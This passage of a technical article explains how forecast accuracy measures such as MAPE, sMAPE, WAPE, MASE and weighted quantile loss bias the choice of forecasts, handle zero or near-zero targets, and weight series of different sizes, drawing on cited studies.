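The integral is now the forecast's expected absolute error when the outcome has density g, and c does not depend on the forecast. The median minimises expected absolute error, so the best forecast under MAPE is the median of g. Gneiting calls it the median of order −1, or (−1)-median, because the weight 1/y is y to the power −1.

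The same steps work for discrete outcomes. In the example, the quiet day has a weight of 0.4 / 2 = 0.2 and the busy day has 0.6 / 10 = 0.06. After rescaling, the quiet day has 77% of the weight, so the (−1)-median is 2.

The weights are larger for smaller outcomes, so the (−1)-median is never above the ordinary median, and the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. Gneiting's simulated asset price is near zero so often that c is infinite and no (−1)-median exists. Lowering any positive forecast then reduces its expected percentage error, and the best forecast in that simulation is 0.0000000001, with a MAPE of 100%.

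*Using the Mean Absolute Percentage Error for Regression Models* (2015) proves that finding the best model under MAPE is equivalent to minimising weighted absolute error, with each observation weighted by one over its target. A model trained this way also predicts the (−1)-median.

### The size of the bias

Many quantities that cannot fall below zero, such as sales and prices, have a long upper tail. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome follows a bell curve, is a common model for them. If the logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the density is proportional to

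(1/y) · exp( −(ln y − μ)² / 2σ² ).

Dividing by y is the same as multiplying by exp(−ln y). Completing the square in the exponent then gives another lognormal density with the same σ, but with μ − σ² in place of μ. The three best forecasts are therefore

- under MAPE: median · e^(−σ²)
- under absolute error: median
- under squared error: median · e^(σ²/2), the mean

With a median of 100, about two thirds of outcomes lie between 37 and 272 when σ = 1, and between 61 and 165 when σ = 0.5. The table gives the expected scores of the three forecasts in both cases. The last column is the WAPE over a large number of such forecasts.

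| σ | Forecast | Expected MAPE | WAPE over many forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8, the (−1)-median | 68.3% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 100, the median | 112.6% | 68.3% |
| 1 | 164.9, the mean | 197.2% | 76.6% |
| 0.5 | 77.9, the (−1)-median | 38.3% | 42.0% |
| 0.5 | 100, the median | 43.4% | 38.3% |
| 0.5 | 113.3, the mean | 50.5% | 39.5% |

At σ = 1 the MAPE-optimal forecast is 63% below the median, and sales would exceed it on 84% of days. The gap falls to 22% at σ = 0.5 and 1% at σ = 0.1 because it depends on σ². The choice between MAPE and WAPE barely affects the best forecast for a company that forecasts its total annual electricity use to within a few percent, but for daily sales of single products it can matter more than the choice of model.

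Uncertainty usually grows with the horizon, so the best forecast under MAPE falls further below the median each week. If demand is lognormal with a constant median of 100, and σ is 0.3 for next week and 0.6 for a later week, the MAPE-optimal forecasts are 91 and 70. A planner could mistake this drop for a forecast of declining demand.

Quantile forecasts also shift if each loss is divided by its own target before averaging. With σ = 1, the true 0.9-quantile is 360, but the forecast with the lowest expected score is 133, which sales would exceed on 39% of days instead of 10%. Squaring the percentage errors moves the best point forecast even lower than MAPE does, to 22.3. A theorem in Gneiting's paper covers all of these cases by showing that multiplying a consistent score by any weight that depends on the outcome makes it consistent for the same summary of the reweighted distribution.

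### Choosing models and ordering stock by MAPE

Companies often use an accuracy measure to choose between models that were not trained on it, and the measure's bias affects that choice too. In the lognormal case with σ = 1, a model that always forecasts the correct median has a MAPE of 113%. Multiplying every forecast by 0.37 reduces the MAPE to 68%. A company that compares the two versions by MAPE will therefore choose the one whose forecasts are usually too low.

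Tofallis (2021), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, says that MAPE systematically tends to select methods whose predictions are too low, and that few practitioners know this. Many practitioners use the measure, and Gneiting collects four surveys of its use in businesses and other organisations. The share of respondents using the absolute percentage error was 9% in the 1982 survey and between 44% and 52% in the three later ones, from 1995 to 2007.

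Jose's *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* analyses percentage errors, which divide by the outcome and can reward low forecasts, and relative errors, which divide by the forecast and can reward high ones. A high forecast increases the denominator of the relative error, and in the lognormal example with σ = 1 the best forecast under this measure is 272. This explains why Gneiting's optimist beat the statistician on relative error. Jose also tested ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts into one. Combinations that were always lower than the mean or median generally scored better on percentage errors, and those that were always higher ranked better on relative errors.

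In *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) has served its duty*, a study by the software vendor Blue Yonder, Malte Tichy simulates a supermarket that orders stock according to the daily forecast with the lowest MAPE. Its five products have known average selling rates, from 0.01 to 100 units a day. In the first version, sales vary only as much as they would if customers arrived independently at a constant rate (a Poisson distribution). The second version adds some further variability.

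| True daily rate | Best forecast under MAPE | Bias | Best forecast with extra variability | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | +9,900% | 1 | +9,900% |
| 0.1 | 1 | +900% | 1 | +900% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | −10% | 6 | −40% |
| 100 | 99 | −1% | 72 | −28% |

The products that sell 10 and 100 units a day have the expected bias, which grows with the variability. The two slowest-selling products are over-forecast because a percentage error is undefined on a day without sales, so the study drops those days and keeps only days with at least one unit sold.

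Blue Yonder sells forecasting software and the article campaigns against MAPE, but the figures are easy to check. Dividing the Poisson probabilities for a rate of 10 by the number of units sold gives a distribution with a median of 9, as in the table. The article's claim that such a shop would soon go out of business is less well supported. Its tables show forecasts and biases but not stock levels or profits, and a shop would normally order more than its point forecast as a safety margin.

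### Forecasts that do not add up

Retailers forecast the same sales at several levels, for example by store and by region, and usually want the forecasts to be coherent, meaning that the store forecasts add up to the regional one. Kolassa, in *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), points out that this requirement conflicts with most accuracy measures. The mean of a total is the sum of the means, but the same is not generally true of medians or (−1)-medians.

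Kolassa's example has two series with the same skewed distribution (gamma, with a mean of 2) and their total. The table lists the best forecasts under each measure for different ways the two series can move together.

| Measure | Each series | Sum of the two | Total, uncorrelated | Total, correlation 0.78 | Total, correlation −0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
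| Absolute error | 1.68 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 3.42 | 3.83 |
| MAPE | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.67 | 1.67 | 3.56 |

Under MAPE, the best forecast for the total of two uncorrelated series is almost twice the sum of the best separate forecasts. High sales in one series often offset low sales in the other, so the total is less uncertain relative to its size and its forecast is less biased. A strong positive correlation reduces this offsetting and narrows the gap. MAPE-optimal forecasts in a hierarchy do add up when the series always move in exact proportion, so Kolassa's claim that they never do is slightly too strong.

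The absolute error, and therefore WAPE, has a milder version of the problem. For skewed demand, the median lies below the mean, so forecasts with an excellent WAPE can still understate total volume. In the lognormal example with σ = 1, forecasting the median for every product would understate total sales by 39%. Kolassa recommends the squared error for forecasts that must add up, but also asks whether they need to.

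### Whether forecasters exploit the asymmetry

People may not submit the forecast with the best expected score. In *Mean absolute percentage error and bias in economic forecasting*, McKenzie (2011) developed a theoretical framework in which forecasters bias their predictions downwards because their loss depends on the absolute percentage error. The framework shows that this would be rational for them, but not that it is common.

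In *The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry*, an opinion piece in the practitioner journal Foresight (2025), supply-chain manager Patrick Bower argues that the influence of a measure's asymmetry on forecasts is a myth. He recalls leading a consulting team about 20 years earlier that analysed demand forecasts in several businesses. Every business forecast too high, whichever accuracy measure it used. The team traced this to sales and marketing staff who believed in their own plans, and to planners who added these departments' estimates together without checking for overlap.

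Bower found occasional deliberate distortion. Some teams kept a forecast high to postpone bad news or protect a budget, and a few people forecast low to beat the forecast later. None of this was related to the accuracy measure, which Bower suspects few commercial staff could explain. Gaming the measure would also leave unsold stock if the forecast were too high, and customers without goods if it were too low.

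These are one consultant's recollections, without figures, but the upward bias is plausible. In the same issue of Foresight, Paul Goodwin cites an analysis of around 147,000 company forecasts in which manual adjustments by staff significantly reduced accuracy, especially upward ones.

Bower's conclusion that accuracy measures do not promote under-forecasting goes further than this evidence supports. It may be right about people who do not know the formula, but a program that tries a thousand settings and keeps the one with the lowest MAPE will drift towards low forecasts without anyone intending it. Jose's combinations of analysts' forecasts benefited from being low in the same way. A company can easily have both a model that forecasts too low and a sales team that adjusts the result too far upwards.

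A measure can counter a bias from either source by penalising it directly. In Nicolas Vandeput's VN1 competition, which the same issue describes, more than 250 participants or teams forecast sales for over 15,000 combinations of product and location. He ranked them by total absolute error plus the size of the overall bias, both as percentages. For a large number of products with the same sales distribution, this combined score is lowest when every forecast is the mean. Raising every forecast by one unit changes the average error by at most one unit, but it changes the bias term by a full unit, down if the forecasts are below the mean and up if they are above it.

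### When relative error is what the user wants

Some users care about errors relative to the size of the actual value. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) gives the examples of finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and pricing, where customers sometimes react more to relative than to absolute changes.

Blue Yonder's article strongly criticises MAPE but describes another good use for it. A policy meant to apply equally to all countries needs national income forecasts that are about as accurate for Tuvalu, with $66 million, as for the United States, with about $25 trillion. One model is wrong by 3% for the United States and 200% for Tuvalu, and another by 4% and 10%. The first has the lower WAPE (3% against 4%), but the second has a far lower MAPE (7% against 101.5%) and is clearly better for this purpose. Forecasting the (−1)-median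 does little harm here because national income is fairly predictable. If σ were 0.03, the best forecast under MAPE would be less than 0.1% below the median.

In other applications, equal weighting is unwelcome. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares MAPE with a loss that gives large areas more weight. In the baseline, the percentage error is 2 in every area. In a second scenario, the errors are smaller in every area except the smallest, and MAPE rises to 2.5 while the other loss falls from 11.08 to 2.9. In a third, most errors are smaller than in the baseline but the prediction for the largest area is much less accurate, so MAPE falls to 1.97 while the other loss rises to 18.19. The two measures therefore rank the three scenarios in opposite orders. According to the paper, its losses have no intuitive interpretation, unlike percentage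 errors.

Part of the dispute comes from two meanings of "symmetric". R-bloggers' *Errors on percentage errors* repeats the point that MAPE is symmetric on a percentage scale, since forecasts of 90 and 110 for a target of 100 both have an error of 10%. This comparison holds the target fixed, but a forecaster has to choose a forecast before the target is known, and the errors are then asymmetric. A forecast of 7 has an error of 600% if the outcome is 1, while a forecast of 1 has an error of 86% if the outcome is 7.

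The (−1)-median is the best forecast under MAPE because MAPE divides each error by the outcome itself. A user who wants errors in proportion to size can instead divide by a size known in advance, such as last year's average sales. The divisor is then a constant, so the best forecast is the median.

### The log accuracy ratio

Tofallis proposes replacing the percentage error with the logarithm of the accuracy ratio, ln(f / y), where f is the forecast and y is the outcome. A perfect forecast has a log ratio of 0. A forecast of double the outcome has a log ratio of 0.69 and a forecast of half the outcome has −0.69, so errors by the same factor have the same size in both directions. MAPE scores these two forecasts as 100% and 50%.

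The mean squared log ratio is lowest, in expectation, when ln f equals the mean of ln y, so the best forecast is the geometric mean of the outcomes. Tofallis proves the corresponding result for regression models fitted by least squares. Taking absolute values instead of squares makes the median the best forecast, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the outcomes.

For the lognormal product, the geometric mean equals the median, so the best forecast under the log ratio is 100 whether σ is 1 or 0.5. For the product that sells 2 or 10 units, the squared log ratio rewards a forecast of 5.3 and the absolute log ratio rewards 10. Tofallis also ran simulations on data with multiplicative errors, where scatter grows with size, and found the log ratio far superior to MAPE for choosing between models. The log ratio is designed for such errors, so the result is weaker evidence about data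 with other kinds of error.

Scoring with the log ratio no longer pulls forecasts below the median, but they still fall below the mean. With σ = 1, a company that forecasts 100 for every product will sell 65% more in total than it planned for. Forecasts at one level of a hierarchy also do not add up to the forecasts at the level above, and the logarithm is undefined when the forecast or the target is zero.

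### Dividing by a total that nobody knows in advance

The wQL and WAPE also divide by outcomes, but by the sum of many instead of a single one. When the sum contains only one observation, WAPE is the percentage error, so its best forecast is the (−1)-median. The best forecast moves towards the median as more observations are added, and the product that sells 2 or 10 units shows how fast.

Suppose the days are independent and the forecaster submits the same number for each of n days. Let K be the number of busy days, so the total sold is 2n + 8K. A forecast of 2 is wrong by 8 on every busy day, which gives a WAPE of 8K / (2n + 8K). A forecast of 10 is wrong by 8 on every quiet day, which gives a WAPE of 8(n − K) / (2n + 8K). The expected WAPE changes linearly as the forecast goes from 2 to 10, so either 2 or 10 must be the best forecast. Averaging each WAPE over the possible values of K gives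 the following results.

| Days pooled | Expected WAPE, forecast 2 | Expected WAPE, forecast 10 | Weight of a quiet day relative to a busy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 160.0% | 5.00 |
| 2 | 60.8% | 96.0% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 65.2% | 74.2% | 1.71 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.0% | 1.45 |
| 5 | 68.0% | 60.2% | 1.33 |
| very many | 70.6% | 47.1% | 1.00 |

With one, two or three days the best forecast is 2, and from four days on it is 10, the median.

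The last column shows why the switch happens. Each error is divided by y + R, where y is its own target and R is the sum of the others. Its average weight is E[1 / (y + R)], and a quiet day has more weight than a busy one because it makes the total smaller. With a single day, R is zero and the weight is 1/y, as in MAPE. As the pool grows, R becomes much larger than y and the weights become almost equal. A busy day is 1.5 times as likely as a quiet one, so the median scores better once a quiet day's weight is less than 1.5 times a busy day's, which happens at four days.

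The forecast with the lowest expected WAPE is not always the one that most often has the lowest WAPE. With three days, a forecast of 10 has a lower WAPE than a forecast of 2 whenever at least two days are busy, which happens 65% of the time. The forecast of 2 still has the lower average WAPE, because the forecast of 10 has a WAPE of 400% in the rare case of three quiet days. On any single set of outcomes, all models have the same denominator, so WAPE ranks them exactly as the sum of absolute errors does. The distortion appears when the ratios are averaged over many small pools, or when a forecast is chosen to minimise the expected ratio.

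Skill scores in weather forecasting have the same problem, because they divide by the score of a simple reference forecast, and that score also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters can do no better, in expectation, than to report what they believe. They note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, which rates probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, they cite Murphy's 1973 result that the benefit of reporting something else becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. They add that similar arguments may apply to other skill scores, and the wQL at q = 0.5 behaves this way in the table.

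The effect is far too small to notice in most retail datasets, where one sum covers thousands of series. It can become noticeable when one series dominates the total. In the running example, product A accounts for 92% of all units sold, so the denominator of the WAPE over all six forecasts depends almost entirely on two targets. The effect can also become noticeable when the software computes a ratio for each small group and then averages the ratios, as fev does for datasets with several target columns.

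Independence between series matters as much as the number of forecasts. Suppose a thousand shops all sell 2 units on a quiet day and all sell 10 on a busy one, because the weather is the same everywhere. The WAPE for a day is then |y − f| / y, as for a single shop, and a forecast of 2 gives the lowest average of the daily WAPEs however many shops there are. Summing the errors and the targets over many days before dividing makes 10 the best forecast again.

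## Targets at or near zero

Most of the MAPE in the running example came from day 2 of product C, when the forecast was three units and one was sold. If none had been sold, MAPE would be undefined because the formula would divide an error of three units by zero. Even a correct forecast of zero would leave it undefined, because the percentage error would be 0 / 0.

Targets slightly above zero are a less obvious problem than zeros because the calculation still returns a number. Suppose C is a cheese sold by weight and the shop forecasts sales of 3 kg. Sales of 1 kg give a percentage error of 200%, sales of 100 g give 2,900% and sales of 10 g give 29,900%, although the forecast misses by between 2 and 3 kg each time. If a quantity can come arbitrarily close to zero, its expected MAPE may be infinite, as it was for Gneiting's simulated asset price. More data does not help in that case, because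 the measured MAPE jumps whenever an even smaller target appears.

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, by Hyndman and Koehler, tested four simple methods on three real series, including monthly returns on Walt Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, which both contain exact zeros. So many of the established measures were infinite or undefined that only the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which the paper proposed, worked for all three series. MASE divides a method's average error by the average past error of a naive forecast, which usually avoids a zero denominator.

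### Repairs to MAPE

Analysts and software avoid the division by zero in several ways. The table shows the result of each for the six median forecasts in the running example. The first results column uses the original sales. In the second and third, C sells nothing on day 2, and the forecast for that day is 3 and 30 respectively.

| Treatment | C sells 1, forecast 3 | C sells 0, forecast 3 | C sells 0, forecast 30 |
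|---|---|---|---|
| Drop zero targets | 43.3% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Denominator at least 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 43.3% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷% | 2.3 × 10¹⁸% |
| Denominator at least 1 | 43.3% | 60.0% | 510.0% |
| Denominator at least 10 | 10.8% | 12.5% | 57.5% |
| Median instead of mean | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Symmetric MAPE | 27.3% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
| WAPE, for comparison | 7.6% | 7.6% | 8.8% |

Dropping zero targets removes the worst forecast from the average. When C's sales fall from one to zero, the MAPE falls from 43.3% to 12.0%, even though the forecast for C is now further off, and it would still be 12.0% if that forecast were 3,000. Dropping zero targets also changes which forecast scores best, because only days with sales count, as with the slowest sellers in Blue Yonder's simulated supermarket.

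Scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, keeps zero targets when it computes MAPE but never lets the denominator fall below machine epsilon, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. This prevents a crash, but a nonzero forecast for a zero target usually makes the score enormous. The percentage errors on the other targets are then lost in rounding, so a comparison between two models depends only on their forecasts for zero targets. If a day has even a small chance of no sales, the forecast with the best expected score is exactly zero.

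A larger floor gives more sensible numbers, but the score then depends on the floor. The MAPE is 60.0% with a floor of 1 unit and 12.5% with a floor of 10 units. The floor also affects which forecast is best. Suppose a product sells nothing on 20% of days and 5 units on the other 80%. MAPE weights each outcome by its probability divided by the denominator, so the selling days have a weight of 0.8 / 5 = 0.16. With a floor of 1, the zero days have a weight of 0.2, which is larger, so the best forecast is zero. With a floor of 2, their weight is only 0.1, so the best forecast is 5.

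The median absolute percentage error (MdAPE) is the median of the absolute percentage errors. Armstrong and Collopy compared accuracy measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series, and recommended MdAPE for selecting the most accurate method when many series are available. A few infinite errors don't make it infinite, but it ignores how large the errors are in the worse half of the forecasts. For the product that sells 2 units on 40% of days and 10 on the rest, a constant forecast of 10 has an MdAPE of zero. If more than half the targets are zero, any method that always forecasts a positive number has an infinite MdAPE.

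### Symmetric MAPE

The most widely used repair divides by the average of target and forecast instead of by the target alone. The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) is

sMAPE = (1/n) · Σ ( 2|y − f| / (|y| + |f|) ),

which lies between 0 and 200%. It is undefined only when target and forecast are both zero, a case that analysts usually count as no error.

The name "symmetric MAPE" is misleading because the measure penalises a low forecast more than a high forecast that misses by the same amount. For a target of 100, a forecast of 90 has an error of 10.5%, while a forecast of 110 has an error of 9.5%. The measure is symmetric only in that swapping the target and forecast leaves the error unchanged.

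Foresight revisited the measure in a 2025 special feature, which opened with a history of the dispute by Rob Hyndman, co-author of the MASE paper. An older post by Hyndman, republished by R-bloggers, tells that history in detail. In 1985 Armstrong pointed out MAPE's bias towards low forecasts and proposed an adjusted version with y + f in the denominator. In 1993 Makridakis introduced the name "symmetric MAPE" for a version with |y + f|, and the 2000 paper on the M3 forecasting competition went back to Armstrong's formula. Chen and Yang wrote the denominator as |y| + |f| in a 2004 working paper.

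The three versions of sMAPE agree when no actual or forecast value is negative. But if a shop forecasts net sales of −3 units for a week because it expects many returns, and its net sales are 2, Armstrong's formula gives an error of −1,000%, Makridakis's gives 1,000%, and Chen and Yang's gives 200%. Hyndman considers the last version the most sensible, but prefers plain MAPE where it makes sense, or MASE. He also says that no definition of sMAPE reproduces the published M3 results.

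In the same feature, *Sparse-Proof sMAPE* (Smyl, 2025) proposed a variant of sMAPE for non-negative data, designed to handle both large values and sparse series. *Know Your Errors!* (Kolassa, 2025), a commentary written in response, urged forecasters to simulate how an error measure behaves in various situations before relying on it.

Smyl's abbreviation, msMAPE, also stands for an older modified sMAPE whose denominator is |y| + |f| + 0.1 but never less than 0.6. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) calls this floor ad hoc, because the right threshold depends on the scale of the series. If a shop sells 6 bottles against a forecast of 3, the floored measure gives 66%. If the shop counts in cases of 24, the same sales and forecast give 42%. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (Benziane, Lardeux and colleagues, 2025) adopted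 the floor for grocery and snack sales because values near zero had made sMAPE unstable.

Kolassa (2026) goes further in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* and argues that nobody should use sMAPE. When the target is zero, the error is 2|f| / |f|, or 200%, for every forecast except zero itself. Forecasts of 3 and 30 therefore have the same score in the table above, and so would a forecast of 0.01. If the targets are counts, sMAPE also always favours whole-number forecasts, and for series with enough zeros it favours a forecast of zero. For a product that sells either 0 or 5 units a day, a forecast of 5 has an error of 200% on every day without sales, and a forecast of zero has an error of 200% on every day with sales, so zero is the best forecast when more than half the days have no sales.

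### Percentage errors in two 2026 studies

Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, show how these problems affect a comparison of methods. They tested TimesFM-3, a 330-million-parameter forecasting model that Google released in August 2026, against classical statistical methods. They generated 7,200 series from nine known processes, with histories of 24 to 200 steps, to be sure that the model had not seen the data in training. Every method forecast the next 12 steps.

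One of the nine processes simulates intermittent demand. Each step has a 30% chance of a sale, and the average sale is 5 units. MAPE was undefined for all 800 of these series, as expected, since the chance of a sale at 12 steps in a row is about one in two million. The MAPE comparison therefore excludes the process on which the measures disagree most.

Symmetric MAPE was defined on the intermittent series but uninformative. TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE and quantile loss of the six main methods on these series, yet its sMAPE was the worst, between 192% and 199%. Its forecasts were close to zero but rarely equal to it, so its error was nearly 200% at every step. A naive forecast that repeats the last observed value had the best sMAPE, 84% to 87%, because that value is zero 70% of the time and each zero forecast of a zero outcome counts as perfect.

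Ebrahim and colleagues also report that MAPE and MASE rank the methods differently on a seasonal process whose values stay near 100. The seasonal naive forecast has the lowest MAPE (2.36%), ahead of TimesFM-3 (2.80%) and AutoARIMA, an automated classical method (2.86%). AutoARIMA has the lowest MASE whenever the history has at least 48 steps. Pooling is a likelier cause of the difference than MAPE's asymmetry, which is their explanation. The MAPE figures average all four history lengths, including the shortest, where AutoARIMA did very badly, while the MASE figures are separate for each length. Averaging MASE over the four lengths gives the same order as MAPE, with 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast, 1.23 for TimesFM-3 and 1.27 for AutoARIMA. On series this far from zero, percentage error is nearly proportional to absolute error, so the two measures should mostly agree.

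In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) forecast hourly bike rentals in Seoul. They split the 8,760 hours into five parts and forecast each part with a model trained on the other four. The average error was 14.57 bikes and the MAPE was 16.62%. They conclude that hours with little demand dominate the percentage error, since a miss of 14 bikes adds little to it at busy times.

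The paper does not break down its errors by level of demand, but a rough check supports its claim. The public dataset averages about 705 rentals an hour, so the WAPE of these forecasts would be about 2%, an eighth of the MAPE, which suggests larger percentage errors on smaller targets. The dataset also has 295 hours with no rentals, when the service was closed, and the paper does not explain how it treated them. For the MAPE to be as low as 16.62%, the calculation must have excluded those hours or set a minimum denominator, or the model must have forecast exactly zero for them.

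Researchers still use MAPE for intermittent demand. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop* (Lei, Ma and Jackson, 2026) reports that correcting forecasts as new sales arrive reduces MAPE even for products with erratic and intermittent sales. Such figures can be safely compared across studies only if the studies treated zeros in the same way. In the running example, the choice of treatment alone moves the score from 10% to 60%, excluding the machine epsilon treatment.

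### When the total is small or arbitrary

A single zero target causes no problem for the wQL and WAPE because they divide by a total. In the table of repairs, the WAPE barely changes when C sells nothing, and it rises from 7.6% to 8.8% when the forecast for that day is ten times as large. The total itself can still cause problems.

If nothing sells during the test period, the total is zero and both measures are undefined. This is unlikely for a large pool of products but common for a single one. In the intermittent process of Ebrahim and colleagues, the chance of 12 steps without a sale is 0.7¹², or 1.4%, so about 11 of the 800 series should have an empty test period. A single WAPE pooled over all 800 would still be defined, but an average of 800 separate WAPEs would not. Leaving out the empty series would not fix the average, because nearly empty series can have extreme values. A series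 that sells one unit in 12 steps, against a constant forecast of 1.5, has a WAPE of 1,700%.

Small totals also arise when the target is the difference between two large flows. Suppose a country imports 5,000 megawatt-hours of electricity in a day and exports 4,950, so its net import is 50. A forecast that is 1% too high for imports and exactly right for exports gives a net import of 100. This error of 50 megawatt-hours produces a WAPE of 0.5% for the two flows together and 100% for the net import.

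Temperatures have a further problem, because 0 °C does not mean an absence of temperature. Suppose the temperatures on four days are 2, −1, 1 and 0 °C, and the forecast misses each by 1 degree. The absolute errors and the absolute targets both add up to 4, so the WAPE is 100%. Software that omits the absolute value in the denominator would divide by 2 and report 200%. In kelvin, the four temperatures add up to 1,094.6 and the WAPE is 0.37%. In degrees Fahrenheit it is 5.5%. The forecasts are equally good in all three units, so none of these percentages measures their quality.

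Moving the zero point does not change how a pooled WAPE or wQL ranks models on the same data, but it can change how MAPE ranks them. The next table shows two models' scores on a day at 1 °C and a day at 20 °C.

| Model | Misses, in degrees | MAPE in °C | MAPE in kelvin | WAPE in °C | WAPE in kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 and 4 | 60% | 0.86% | 23.8% | 0.88% |
| Y | 2 and 2 | 105% | 0.71% | 19.0% | 0.71% |

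Under MAPE, X is better in Celsius and Y is better in kelvin. Y has the lower WAPE on both scales. An average error in degrees is simpler for temperatures than any of these percentages, and it avoids the problem.

### The all-zero forecast

Pooling solves the division problem for intermittent series, but forecasting the median still minimises WAPE, and the median of a series that is zero more than half the time is zero. Suppose demand for a spare part over five weeks is 0, 0, 0, 5 and 0. Forecasting zero every week gives a total error of 5 and a WAPE of 100%. Forecasting the average demand of 1 gives an error of 1 in four weeks and 4 in the other, for a WAPE of 8 / 5 = 160%. A warehouse that ordered according to the better-scoring forecast would never stock the part.

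An all-zero forecast always has a WAPE of 100%, because its absolute errors equal the absolute targets. This makes 100% a useful benchmark. A model with a higher WAPE has a larger total absolute error than the all-zero forecast, but the model may still be more useful if it gets total demand right.

The simulation with TimesFM-3 shows the effect on a larger scale. Ebrahim and colleagues added an all-zero forecast to the comparison on the intermittent series, and this forecast had the lowest MASE at every history length.

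| Point forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every step | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3 (median) | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3 (mean of its nine quantiles) | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Mean of the series' past | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |

TimesFM-3 scored more than 20% better than the classical methods on MASE, but the order reverses on the RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error), which is based on squared errors and so favours forecasts of the mean. Most of the MASE advantage came from forecasting close to zero, which Ebrahim and colleagues note would leave a shop persistently out of stock. Switching to the mean of the model's quantiles nearly removed the bias, but it raised the MASE by around a third.

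### Why upper quantiles are informative

The wQL at high levels does not have this weakness. At level q, each unit of demand above the forecast adds 2q to the numerator, so an all-zero forecast has a wQL of exactly 2q. The next table compares this with the lowest achievable wQL for the simulation's intermittent process, which has a 30% chance of a sale and an average sale of 5 units. The figures assume a large pool and a forecaster who knows the process exactly.

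| Level | Best forecast | Its wQL | wQL of the all-zero forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 121% | 160% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 76% | 180% |
| 0.95 | 7 | 44% | 190% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 11% | 198% |

Because 70% of outcomes are zero, zero is the best forecast at every quantile level up to 0.7, so these levels only test whether a model predicts zero. From 0.8 upwards, a good forecast must account for how often sales occur and how large they are, which is what someone setting a stock level needs to know.

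An average over the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 dilutes this information. The perfect forecaster's average wQL is 84%, against 100% for the all-zero forecast, and about three quarters of the 84% comes from levels at which both forecasts are zero. In the simulation, TimesFM-3 had a scaled quantile loss of 0.288 to 0.325, averaged over these nine levels and without the factor 2. The quantiles of each series' own past did slightly better, at 0.282 to 0.314. The classical methods, whose intervals assume a bell curve and so assign some probability to negative sales, had 0.341 to 0.380. The all-zero forecast's loss would have been half its MASE, or 0.334 to 0.359.

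Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, compared models on more than 40,000 real series that contain zeros, including daily sales at Walmart, monthly sales of car parts, and demand for Royal Air Force spare parts. They scored the forecasts only at the 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles, because the lower quantiles are generally zero. Their quantile loss includes the factor 2. They divided each series' loss by the loss that the quantiles of its own past values had on the training data, then averaged over series, whereas the wQL pools the loss across series.

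Five models that learn from one series at a time had similar scores at the median but very different scores at the top on the 30,490 Walmart series.

| Model | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantiles of the series' past | 1.84 | 1.24 |
| iETS | 1.74 | 1.39 |
| GAS-NB | 1.76 | 2.24 |
| TweedieGP | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| Markov Walk | 2.00 | 3.00 |

iETS, GAS-NB and TweedieGP are within about 1% of each other at the median, but at 0.99 the loss of GAS-NB is almost twice that of TweedieGP. The simple quantiles of the past come fourth at the median and second at 0.99. Markov Walk, the weakest model at both levels, assumes a bell curve. Damato and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the distribution that a neural network predicts. The choice made almost no difference at the median, while at 0.99 the Tweedie distribution, which combines a peak at zero with a long upper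 tail, did best on most of the datasets.

Evaluating 0.99-quantile forecasts takes a lot of data. Demand should exceed a correct 0.99-quantile forecast on one day in a hundred, but the Walmart test period has only 28 days, so demand for most products should never exceed the forecast during the test. The score for one product therefore mostly measures how high its forecast was, and only the average over thousands of products can show whether the forecasts were high enough.

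## Series of different size and in different units

Any score for thousands of products depends on how much weight each product gets. In a pooled score, the weights follow from the sizes of the series and the units they happen to be recorded in, rather than from anyone's choice.

### How much each series counts

Write L for the total quantile loss of one series over the test period and Y for its total absolute target. Summing over all series gives

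wQL = ΣL / ΣY = Σ (Y / ΣY) · (L / Y).

The pooled wQL is thus an average of the separate wQLs of the series, weighted by volume. In the running example, the weights are 92% for product A, 7.5% for B and 0.2% for C. The denominator is the same for every model, so a comparison of two models on the same targets depends only on their total losses. Cutting the errors of the median forecasts for A by 2% reduces the total loss by 3.2 units, more than perfect forecasts for C would.

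In *SPADE-S*, Wolff, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for Amazon's demand forecasts. If every series has the same relative error, the quantile loss weights each one in proportion to its volume, and the squared error weights it by the squares of its values. If all forecasts in the running example were 10% too high, A would contribute 440 times as much as C to the sum of absolute errors and more than 140,000 times as much to the sum of squared errors. In practice, small series tend to have larger relative errors, even with an ideal forecaster, so the imbalance is usually a little smaller. In the running example, A accounts for 88% of the absolute errors, slightly less than its share of the volume.

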